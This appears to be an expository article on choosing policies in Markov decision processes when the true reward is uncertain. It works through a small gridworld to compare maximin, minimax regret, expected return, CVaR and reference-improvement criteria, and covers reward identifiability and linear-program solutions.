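# Choosing a reward function or policy when the true reward is uncertain

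## What does it mean to be uncertain about the reward?

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it only partly controls. It is used in much of operations research and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition model (the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the process means finding the policy that collects the most reward in expectation.

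Textbook problems come with a reward function, but in practice somebody has to specify one. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why this is hard. People find it very difficult to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer one thing to another. They would have to do so for every state and action. They also tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value, since a state can look good merely because other good states are reachable from it. A machine can't simply measure the reward either, as it can measure where it ended up after a move. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction".

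The designer or the learning program often has a set of reward functions instead of one. The true reward, which expresses what people actually want, is in this reward set. The agent does not know which one it is but still has to follow a single policy.

### Returns as inner products

A policy's return is its expected total reward. Over a long or endless future, most authors discount: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, with γ between 0 and 1. The return of a policy π under a reward r is then

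J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The alternative is to add up plain rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The choice between the two makes little difference to what follows.

The expression for J mixes two things that are better kept apart, namely where the policy goes and what those places are worth. The occupancy measure separates them. It records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

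d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

(Some authors multiply this by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to one.) The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add over t, and swap the order of the two sums. The reward comes out of the inner one, and what remains is

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) · r(s, a) = d · r.

The return is an inner product, linear in the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) split the evaluation of a policy into a first step that does not involve the reward and a second that is linear.

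Which vectors d can occur? Visits have to balance. The visits to a state s′ consist of the times the process starts there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a) for every s′, with all d(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ is the starting distribution and P the transition model. These flow equations are linear, and together they make the entries of d sum to 1/(1 − γ), so their solutions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Each point in the polytope corresponds to a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d over all actions in s. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole method on this polytope.

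Choosing a policy means choosing a point in a polytope whose shape depends on the transition model, not the reward. The reward determines only which direction in the polytope is better. Because expected return is linear on this polytope, it reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are deterministic policies. A small error in the reward may leave the best corner unchanged, or it may make a distant corner the best one, which produces quite different behaviour.

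### A grid with a doubtful patch

A grid with five columns, 0 to 4, and four rows, 0 to 3, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The agent starts at (0,0), the goal is at (4,0), and five cells form a patch of something whose effect is unknown.

```
row 3   .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  #  .  .
row 1   .  .  #  .  .
row 0   S  #  #  #  G
```

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 12 and ends the walk. Each step gives a reward of −1. Entering a patch cell gives a reward of 0 if the patch is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. The horizon is ten steps, and rewards are not discounted.

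We only need to compare three routes, because no other route to the goal does better than the best of these for any nonnegative patch penalty. The straight route follows row 0 through three patch cells. The middle route goes up to row 1 and crosses one patch cell, (2,1). The outer route goes up to row 3 and crosses none. Since every step has the same penalty, and so does every patch cell, we can group the entries of the occupancy measure into three counts and multiply each by its weight.

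| Route | Goal reached (weight 12) | Steps (weight −1) | Patch entries (weight 0 or −5) | Return if harmless | Return if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 − 4 − 0 = 8 | 12 − 4 − 15 = −7 |
| Middle | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12 − 6 − 0 = 6 | 12 − 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Outer | 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 − 10 − 0 = 2 | 12 − 10 − 0 = 2 |

Changing the reward changes the weights but not the counts. Linearity also holds for policies that randomise. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the straight and the outer route has average counts of 1, 7 and 1.5, so its average returns are 5 and −2.5, halfway between those in the two routes' rows.

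If the patch has a penalty of c, the return is 8 − 3c for the straight route, 6 − c for the middle route, and 2 for the outer route. The straight route is best when c is below 1, the middle route when c is between 1 and 4, and the outer route when c is above 4.

### Where a reward set comes from

Uncertainty about the reward arises most directly when a designer can bound the reward but can't specify it exactly. For example, "the patch's penalty is between 0 and 5" gives two linear inequalities on r. Regan and Boutilier write any collection of such inequalities as C r ≤ b, with one row per inequality, so the reward set is also a polytope. In the grid, a penalty of 0 is the harmless case and a penalty of 5 is the harmful one.

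A second source is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from watching somebody act, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The literature now calls this the feasible set. If the demonstrator has occupancy measure d_E and falls short of the best possible return by at most ε, then

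r · d_E ≥ r · d − ε for every occupancy measure d in the polytope.

Setting ε to zero requires the demonstrator to be optimal. Each d gives one linear inequality on r, and there are far too many to list, but Kim and colleagues use linear programming duality to describe the same set with a short list of inequalities. A reward r is in this set exactly when some function v on states satisfies v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and μ · v − r · d_E ≤ ε. The first condition makes v at least as large as the best achievable value from every state, so the second ensures that the demonstrator falls short of the optimal value by at most ε.

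How much we can learn about c from a person's choice of route depends on how close to optimal we assume the person is. Suppose someone who knows the patch walks the middle route. If we assume that person is optimal, 6 − c must be at least 8 − 3c and at least 2, so c lies between 1 and 4. This narrows the original range of 0 to 5 and excludes both of the original candidates, harmless and harmful. If we assume only that the person's choice is within 2 of the best, we can't exclude any value in the range, because the middle route is 2 short of the best at c = 0 and 1 short at c = 5, and both are allowed.

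Comparisons are the third source. A person looks at two trajectories, A and B, and prefers B. With d_A and d_B for the visit counts of the two trajectories, this becomes

r · (d_B − d_A) ≥ 0,

again one linear inequality. Someone who prefers the outer route to the middle one thereby puts c at 4 or more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list this "hard preference" next to a softer one, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person chooses B with a probability that rises with the difference in return. When that probability q is known, the inequality turns into an equation: the difference in return equals ln(q / (1 − q)). If people pick the middle route over the straight one 88 per cent of the time, then 2c − 2 is about 2 and the patch costs about 2.

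A surprising consequence of this is that noisy comparisons determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The rate of mistakes indicates how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas a perfect judge's comparisons give only their order. As the researchers acknowledge, the result depends heavily on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Real judges' mistakes are unlikely to fit that form exactly.

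Finally, a proxy reward is a reward function that somebody wrote or a program learned as a stand-in for the true one. It is a single reward function, but it defines a set of possible rewards once someone states how far off it may be, for instance that no entry is wrong by more than 5. A designer who penalizes steps, rewards reaching the goal and forgets about the patch has written the harmless reward, and the harmful one differs from it by no more than 5 in any entry.

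The true reward has to satisfy the constraints from every source of evidence, so we combine sources by intersecting the sets of rewards they allow. Adding a constraint can never enlarge the resulting set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks it if that demonstrator has a small enough declared shortfall and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator visited. All of this assumes that the declared shortfalls are correct.

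### What the evidence leaves open

Partial identifiability means that more than one reward function is consistent with the available data. Some of this ambiguity comes from having too little data, but some would remain even with unlimited data.

Two reward functions can differ only in scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the grid, weights of 24, −2 and −10 describe the same preferences as 12, −1 and −5. Scale matters when comparing bad outcomes across candidate rewards, because a candidate written in larger units has larger losses. The extreme case is a reward that is constant everywhere. In the discounted problem, every policy is optimal under it, so it is compatible with any demonstration. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one, but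 a constant reward can still meet these requirements, so they need additional measures to exclude it.

The other is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ on states, the potential, and replace the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the reward may now depend on the next state s′ as well. Each move earns the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, and only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so again no ranking changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this, and also proved that without further assumptions about the decision process these additions and positive scaling are the only changes guaranteed to keep the optimal policy.

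How ambiguous the reward is depends on the demonstrator. A common assumption is that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they take every action sometimes and better actions exponentially more often. Skalse and colleagues show that such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. A perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves the reward far more ambiguous, because optimal behaviour doesn't show which of two bad policies is worse.

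This ambiguity is not a problem if the agent will act in the same environment as the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that, for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, all the compatible rewards rank all policies identically under the same transition model and discount factor. For an optimal demonstrator, they at least share the same optimal policies, provided the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. If the demonstrator instead always picks the same one of several optimal actions, its behaviour also fits a constant reward, and a planner given that reward may do anything. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator.

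### Carrying a reward into a new environment

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour is to use it in a different environment, where ambiguity about the reward is no longer harmless. Shaping is usually blamed for this, but it does no harm by itself if the learned reward is a function of s, a and s′ and the discount factor stays the same, because the added terms then cancel under every transition model.

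A problem arises when the reward depends only on state and action, as it often does, because the potential of the next state then has to enter as an average over the old transition model P. In the entropy-regularised model of behaviour, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) for some Φ (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). (The sign of Φ is a matter of convention.) This difference depends on the old P, so the cancellation fails once P changes, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

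The grid shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose we add a potential of 10 at cell (1,0) and 0 elsewhere to the harmful reward. In the state-action table, "right from the start" now scores −1 − 5 + 10 = 4, and every action out of (1,0) loses an extra 10. The three routes still return −7, 1 and 2. Now suppose a moving walkway carries anyone who steps right from the start past (1,0) to (2,0). The table still includes the bonus of 10 for that step, but the agent never takes an action out of (1,0), so the 10 is never subtracted. The straight route scores 4 − 6 + 11 = 9, so it looks best by a wide margin. Its true return is 12 − 3 − 10 = −1, while the outer route would have returned 2.

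Letting the reward depend on the next state avoids this failure but allows another, through redistribution. Skalse and Abate describe a gridworld with slippery moves, in which "right" leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives +1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for a straight step right and +2 for each diagonal one, which also averages +1. If both rewards reverse their signs for moves to the left, they are equivalent as long as the floor is slippery, and no demonstration there could tell them apart. On a dry floor, where "right" always leads straight right, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

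Their general theorem is that if the two transition models differ anywhere, even in one state, the rewards compatible with the old behaviour include pairs that rank policies in opposite ways under the new model. The data permit this worst case, but a learning program with sensible inductive biases need not produce it. If a change in the model shifts only a small amount of probability, it can move an action's expected reward by at most that probability times the spread of the rewards involved. So when the models are close, only very large rewards can reverse the ranking, and a designer who can bound the rewards has some protection that the theorem doesn't account for.

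Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ either directly or through s₁. If we add 90 to the reward for entering s₁ and subtract 100 from the reward for the step after it, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, they raise the return from the detour by 10.

The remedies for this ambiguity all require extra assumptions or data. Fu and colleagues restrict the learned reward to depend only on the current state. They show that it then carries over to new dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the original dynamics satisfy a technical condition on how states connect. Kang stresses how much Fu and colleagues' adversarial method requires: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, good connections between the states, and training that reaches its exact optimum. Economists instead fix the reward of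 one action in every state in advance, which Kang shows is enough to recover all the others. This is reasonable in a model of bus-engine replacement, where the price of a new engine is known. Skalse and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from several environments, since an ambiguity in one may not be an ambiguity in another.

None of this helps with a state that never appeared in the demonstrations. Suppose all the demonstrations come from a grid without a patch. No policy can enter a patch there, so the penalty for entering one never applies. The harmless and harmful rewards then give every policy the same return, and demonstrators walk straight to the goal under both. When a program that learned from these demonstrations moves to the grid with the patch, it has two rewards that fit its data equally well. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods then pick an arbitrary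 reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were true. If they pick the harmless reward, the agent walks straight ahead, expecting a return of 8, and gets −7 if the patch is harmful.

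## By which criteria can policies be compared when the true reward is unknown?

Planning with an arbitrary reward from the reward set is a poor criterion. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, class it as a "best-case" method because it works when the chosen reward is the true one. A better criterion must also account for how a policy performs under the other candidate rewards.

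R denotes the reward set and D the polytope of occupancy measures. A policy with occupancy measure d has return d · r under each reward r in R. In the grid, the straight route returns 8 if the patch is harmless and −7 if it is harmful, the middle route 6 and 1, and the outer route 2 and 2. Decision theorists study tables like this with unknown "states of nature" in place of unknown rewards. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), they agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, one that another option matches in every state and beats in at least one. A fair coin toss between the straight and outer routes has average returns of 5 and −2.5, so the middle route dominates it. None of the three routes dominates another, and the criteria disagree about how to choose among them.

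### Maximin

Maximin ranks policies by their worst return:

max over d in D of ( min over r in R of d · r ).

The routes' worst returns in the grid are −7, 1 and 2, so maximin picks the outer route. Randomising doesn't improve on this, because no policy returns more than 2 under the harmful reward. Including penalties between 0 and 5 doesn't change the choice either, because a route's return is linear in the penalty and so is lowest at one end of the range.

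Maximin needs no probabilities and guarantees the agent a return of at least 2, whichever reward is true. This suits a designer when the return must not fall below some level. The usual objection is that maximin gives up too much return for this guarantee. Compared with the middle route, the outer route returns 1 more if the patch is harmful and 4 less if it isn't.

The statistician Leonard Savage criticized maximin in 1951 as "ultra-pessimistic" and added that it can make evidence useless. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives a medical example. A planner knows the success rate of the standard treatment but not that of a new one, and can run a trial of any size. As long as the new treatment might be worse, maximin keeps every patient on the standard treatment, whatever the trial finds. This is because any rule that switches patients to the new treatment after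 good results will sometimes switch them after lucky ones, which does harm in the worst state, where the new treatment is inferior.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the rule as an extreme form of risk aversion. Suppose a planner assigns probabilities to the candidate rewards and maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−kz), where z is the return. As k grows, the worst candidate dominates this expected value, however small its probability. In the grid, with a 90 per cent chance that the patch is harmless, the outer route becomes best once k exceeds about 2.3.

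Their other objection is harder to answer. If every option does terribly in one scenario, and almost equally so, maximin bases the whole decision on tiny differences within that scenario. For instance, a planner deciding how much electricity capacity to build might consider a future in which the country also pays for a hydrogen network. The network costs the same whatever the planner builds, but it can make that future the worst one, and maximin then chooses the capacity that does best in that future.

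A defender of maximin can fairly reply to Savage that the pessimism depends on the reward set. If R contains only rewards that people find credible, the worst case could really happen. This reply doesn't help with the hydrogen network, whose cost is credible but irrelevant.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed an alternative in the same 1951 article, a review of Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions, as *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts. Regan and Boutilier note that he suggested it without endorsing it. The idea is to measure each policy against the best that anyone could have done under the same reward:

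Regret(d, r) = ( max over d′ in D of d′ · r ) − d · r,

and then to choose

min over d in D of ( max over r in R of Regret(d, r) ).

The best return in the grid is 8 if the patch is harmless and 2 if it is harmful.

| Route | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outer | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The middle route is the minimax regret choice. Here too, it is enough to check the two ends of the penalty range. The best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions of the penalty, so each route's regret is convex and is largest at one of the ends.

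A policy now loses points under a reward only if some other policy does better under that same reward, so the hydrogen network drops out. Whichever reward is true, no policy beats the middle route by more than 2, so its expected regret can't exceed 2 under any probabilities somebody later supplies. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) argues that this criterion suits software that decides on behalf of a user whose preferences it knows only roughly. Regret here measures how much the user could lose because the software doesn't know their exact preferences.

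Minimax regret also did better on average in the simplest case, which Anderson and Zachary tested. They used two equally likely scenarios, three options and six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, with no other structure. Minimising the worst regret gave an average cost of 0.329, about 4 per cent lower than the 0.343 from minimising the worst cost.

### Randomising between routes

An agent can lower its largest regret further by randomising. If it takes the straight route with probability s and the middle route otherwise, its regret is 2(1 − s) under the harmless reward and 9s + (1 − s) = 1 + 8s under the harmful one. The larger of the two is smallest at s = 0.1, where both are 1.8. So at the start the agent should step right 10 per cent of the time and up otherwise.

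No policy has a largest regret below 1.8. Suppose the patch is harmless with probability 0.8. The expected regrets are then 1.8 for the straight route, 1.8 for the middle route and 4.8 for the outer route, so every mixture of routes averages at least 1.8. A policy's largest regret can't be lower than its average. More generally, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that hedging against several possible models usually requires a randomised policy.

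When the decision covers many people, the mixture can be carried out by dividing them between the options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes a planner choosing between two treatments whose average effects lie in known ranges. The minimax-regret planner gives some patients each treatment, in shares proportional to the largest loss from withholding that treatment from everybody. A single walker in the grid can't be divided this way. One time in ten it goes straight and, if the patch is harmful, has a regret of 9. The figure of 1.8 is an average over the random draw, so the middle route is the better choice for people who want a guarantee for each walk.

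### Irrelevant alternatives

The best-known objection to minimax regret, which Manski traces to Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose the agent could also stop and fence off the patch, which returns 0 if the patch is harmless and 8 if it is harmful. The best return under the harmful reward then rises from 2 to 8, and the largest regrets become 15 for the straight route, 7 for the middle route, 6 for the outer route and 8 for the fence. Adding the fence changes the minimax regret choice from the middle route to the outer route, even though the fence itself is not chosen.

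*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives an example in which one stock has a largest regret of 26 and another has 27. Adding a stock that pays 100 in one economic scenario and nothing in the other two raises the first stock's largest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27, so their ranking reverses.

Pairwise comparisons by minimax regret can even form a cycle. For example, suppose three policies have returns (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) under three rewards. If the policy with the smaller maximum regret wins each pairwise comparison, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no fixed preference order can represent a regret minimiser's choices. Maximin avoids this problem because a policy's worst return doesn't depend on which other policies are available. Anderson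 and Zachary warn that if a public planner picks among projects by minimax regret, a firm could gain by submitting a decoy.

Axiomatic work has narrowed the problem. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, characterises minimax regret with weaker axioms, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts one of them. Roughly, if in every state some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option can't change the choice unless it is chosen itself. The fence matters only because it would be the best option if the patch were harmful. Such an option isn't obviously irrelevant, since it shows how much the agent stands to lose. In a Markov decision process, the options are all the policies that the transition model permits, so nobody can add a decoy without changing the environment. I think the objection has more force in procurement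 than here, but a designer who adds an action to the model should still expect changes elsewhere.

A second objection to minimax regret, which also applies to maximin, is that its choice depends heavily on which candidate rewards are on the list. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner who avoids probabilities because they seem too arbitrary may therefore be relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. In the grid, if the designer had put the upper limit on the penalty at 12 instead of 5, without saying how likely a penalty of 12 is, the middle route's largest regret would be 8 and minimax regret would pick the outer route.

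### Expected return, CVaR and percentiles

With a probability distribution over R, called a prior, the most familiar criterion is the expected return:

max over d in D of E[ d · r ].

Suppose the patch is harmless with probability 0.9. The expected returns are 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 7 = 6.5 for the straight route, 5.5 for the middle route and 2 for the outer route, so the agent should go straight. Since returns are linear in the reward, E[d · r] = d · E[r], and the agent can plan with the average reward. Minimising expected regret leads to the same choice, because the best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on what the agent does.

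Savage's later work provides the strongest argument for this criterion. In 1954 he showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule without implied probabilities must break some axiom that looks reasonable. (Manski replies that Allais and Ellsberg had questioned whether these axioms are so appealing.)

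Critics object that the prior may be hard to justify and that maximizing expected return doesn't limit the loss. Boutilier and colleagues report that some procurement clients didn't want to "leave money on the table", even when the odds of doing so were low, and asked for guarantees. Uncertainty about the reward makes this worse in one respect, because luck in the transitions averages out over many walks of the grid but a mistake about the reward doesn't. If the patch is harmful, the straight route returns −7 on every walk.

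Treating all candidates as equally likely doesn't avoid the need for a prior, because the result depends on how the candidates are divided. Denœux splits one economic scenario into two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and this changes which stock is chosen under equal weighting. Likewise, if a designer listed five kinds of harmful patch and one harmless kind, equal weighting would favor the outer route on the grid instead of the middle one.

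CVaR, or conditional value at risk, lies between expected return and maximin. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of the probability:

CVaR(d) = max over y of { y − E[ max(y − d · r, 0) ] / α }.

With α = 0.2, the worst fifth for the straight route consists of the 10 per cent chance of −7 and another 10 per cent taken from the chance of 8. The average is 0.5. The middle route averages 3.5 and the outer route 2, so CVaR picks the middle route. Setting α to 1 gives the expected return. As α approaches zero, with finitely many candidates of positive probability, CVaR approaches the worst return. (Each d · r is already an average over the transitions, so the risk here comes only from not knowing the reward.)

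The formula can also be read as caution about the prior. The CVaR at 20 per cent equals the lowest expected return that an adversary could produce by changing the prior without raising any candidate's probability more than fivefold. In the grid, the adversary raises the chance of harm from 10 to 50 per cent. This fits a scheme of Anderson and Zachary's in which the planner guards against a set of probability distributions. The planner maximises expected return if the set contains only one distribution, and follows maximin if it contains all of them.

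CVaR requires a prior and a value for α, both of which are open to doubt, and the probabilities of rare bad cases are the hardest to estimate. However, the choice of policy need not be sensitive to either. With the 90 per cent prior, the middle route has the best CVaR for any α between 0.125 and 0.5. With α fixed at 0.2, it has the best CVaR whenever the chance of harm is between 4 and 16 per cent. A designer can test for sensitivity in the same way on a larger problem.

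A percentile criterion uses the same two numbers differently. It looks for the highest return y that the agent can count on with a stated probability:

max over d in D of ( the largest y with Pr( d · r ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α ).

For α = 0.2, the straight route wins with y = 8, because it returns 8 with probability 0.9. For any α below 0.1, the harmful reward counts in full and the outer route wins. The middle route does not win for any α. The statement "with at least 80 per cent probability, the return is 8 or more" is easy to understand and check, but it would still be true if the harmful return were −7,000 instead of −7. Ignoring the size of the loss could be an advantage if a designer knows roughly how likely a disaster is but not how large. More often it is a serious defect, which CVaR repairs by averaging over the tail. Regan and Boutilier, who credit Delage and Mannor with applying the percentile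 criterion to Markov decision processes, say that the criterion can be less pessimistic than maximin but gives no bound on performance.

### Improvement over a reference policy

Sometimes there is already a policy that people trust, such as the one in use. Call its occupancy measure d₀. The designer can then maximise the smallest improvement over it:

max over d in D of ( min over r in R of (d − d₀) · r ).

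The reference policy scores zero, so the best score is never negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference under every reward in the set, which neither maximin nor minimax regret guarantees. Regret also compares a policy with a reference, but for each reward r, the reference is the best policy for r.

Suppose the reference policy in the grid is a fair coin toss between the straight and outer routes, with returns of 5 and −2.5. Switching to the middle route improves these by 1 and 3.5. A mixture of 25 per cent straight and 75 per cent middle has returns of 6.5 and −1, an improvement of 1.5 in both cases, which is the largest worst-case improvement possible.

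But if the reference is one of the three routes, the criterion recommends no change. For example, moving from the outer to the middle route gains 4 if the patch is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful, so the smallest improvement is −1. In general, the agent switches from an undominated reference policy only to one with the same returns under every candidate. Critics can fairly call this a bias towards whatever people did before. One can reply that the criterion is meant only to test whether a change is safe, and that the result is only as good as the reference.

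### Zero points and units

So far we have compared the return under one reward with the return under another, which assumes that a return of 2 means the same thing under both. We often can't check this assumption from demonstrations, because they don't determine a reward's zero point (which potential shaping can change) or its unit (which rescaling can change).

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 30 instead of 12, but only under the harmful reward. The three routes' returns under that reward rise by 18, to 11, 19 and 20, and the outer route is still the best of them. But each route's worst return is now the one under the harmless reward, so maximin picks the straight route. The regrets under the harmful reward are still 9, 1 and 0, so minimax regret still picks the middle route.

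If the goal's value is restored to 12 and the whole harmful reward is multiplied by 0.1, the harmful returns become −0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the regrets become 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The straight route's largest regret is then 0.9, which is less than the middle route's 2, so minimax regret picks the straight route. The following table shows which of the three routes each criterion picks when the patch has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and α = 0.2.

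| Criterion | Original rewards | Goal worth 30 in the harmful reward | Harmful reward × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Outer | Straight | Outer |
| Minimax regret | Middle | Middle | Straight |
| Expected return | Straight | Straight | Straight |
| CVaR | Middle | Straight | Straight |
| Percentile | Straight | Straight | Straight |
| Smallest improvement over the coin toss | Middle | Middle | Middle |

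Expected return is less stable than it looks in this table. Adding a constant to all of a candidate's returns never affects the choice, but multiplying them by k has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by k. If we multiply the harmful reward by 10 instead of 0.1, the expected returns become 0.2, 6.4 and 3.8, and the middle route is chosen. The comparison with a reference policy is the criterion least affected by such changes. Rescaling a candidate can change the size of an improvement, and so the choice among safe changes, but it can't turn an improvement into a loss.

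These examples also bear on the axiomatic case for maximin over minimax regret, which is weaker when the uncertainty is about rewards than when it is about the world. Denœux reports a theorem of Arrow and Hurwicz that under four axioms, one of which minimax regret violates, a choice may depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. He takes this as a good argument for rules that weigh those two outcomes, of which maximin is the most pessimistic. But finding a policy's worst outcome across rewards requires a common zero point. Similarly, Puppe and Schlag (2006) conclude that the axioms that lead to maximin single out that rule only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states always lie below those in all the others, the axioms also permit ignoring the bad states.

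### Why the rewards need bounds

Minimax regret can fail to rank policies when the reward's scale isn't fixed. Suppose that whenever R contains a reward, it also contains every positive multiple of it, as the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator does. Multiplying a reward by k multiplies every regret under it by k, so the outer route's regret of 6 becomes 6k, which has no upper limit. Any policy that isn't optimal under every reward in R therefore has infinite worst-case regret. If no policy is optimal under all of them, every policy ties.

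Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the demonstrator always takes the first of three actions and the agent then moves to a different environment. If the agent's policy takes the first action with probability p, its regret under one compatible reward is (1 − p)k / (1 − γ), where k can be arbitrarily large. This regret is unbounded unless p is 1. If p is 1, another compatible reward gives a regret of γk / (1 − γ), which is also unbounded.

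Some unbounded reward sets still leave at least one policy with bounded regret. If the goal and the steps keep their values in the grid and only the patch penalty has no upper limit, the regrets of the straight and middle routes grow without limit, but the outer route's largest regret stays at 6. The problem arises when the set is unbounded in directions that let every policy's regret grow. Most work assumes bounds. Regan and Boutilier take the reward polytope to be bounded, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) includes an upper bound on the utilities among its axioms for regret.

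Any bound will make the numbers finite, but the choice of bound can affect which policy is chosen. One common method restricts every reward entry to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that it isn't clear what bias this introduces compared with some other bounded set. Another option is to divide each candidate by the gap between its best and worst possible returns. In the grid, the worst the agent can do is wander for all ten steps, which returns −10 if the patch is harmless and −60 if the agent enters a harmful cell at every step. The gaps are 18 and 62. After division, the largest regrets are 0.15 for the straight route, 0.11 for the middle route and 0.33 for the outer route, so the middle route still wins. A horizon of 30 steps would lower the worst possible returns and widen the gaps to 38 and 182. The straight route would then win, although the returns of all three routes would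 not change.

The designer can fix the units more safely by using something whose value they know. Both of the original grid rewards subtract 1 for each step and add 12 for reaching the goal, so a return of 2 means the same under either. Multiplying the harmful reward by 0.1 would imply that the penalty for a step is only a tenth as large when the patch is harmful, which the designer can reject outright.

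## How is a robust policy computed, and how much do a few questions to the designer help?

Suppose the transition model is known and the designer has fixed the units and bounds of the rewards, so that the reward set R is a polytope, C r ≤ b. Choosing a policy is then an optimisation problem over two polytopes, D for the occupancy measures and R for the rewards. This problem is easy for maximin but hard in general for minimax regret, and most of the algorithms below are attempts to get around that difficulty.

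### Maximin as a linear program

Start with a finite list of candidate rewards r₁, …, r_K. Introduce one extra variable t for the guaranteed return:

maximise t subject to t ≤ d · rᵢ for i = 1, …, K, and d in D.

The largest possible t is the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve. The objective and all the constraints, including the flow equations that define D, are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables.

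A polytope contains infinitely many rewards, and we can't write a constraint for each. Duality gets rid of them. Fix d and suppose we find a vector y with no negative entries such that Cᵀy = −d. Then every reward in R satisfies

d · r = −y · (C r) ≥ −y · b,

so −b · y is a floor under the return, whichever reward is true. By linear programming duality, the highest such floor equals the worst return. The agent can therefore choose d and y together:

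maximise −b · y subject to Cᵀy = −d, y ≥ 0, and d in D.

In the grid, the only unknown is the patch penalty c, with c ≤ 5 and −c ≤ 0. For a route with n patch entries, the best y has weight n on the upper bound and 0 on the lower bound, so the floor is the known part of the return minus 5n. The floors for the three routes are −7, 1 and 2, as before.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works through these programs and describes what their solutions look like. As long as R is closed and bounded, some stationary policy is optimal, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A policy that remembers the whole history also has an occupancy measure in D, some stationary policy has the same one, and the return depends on nothing else. (None of this works for uncertain transitions, because the return isn't linear in them.)

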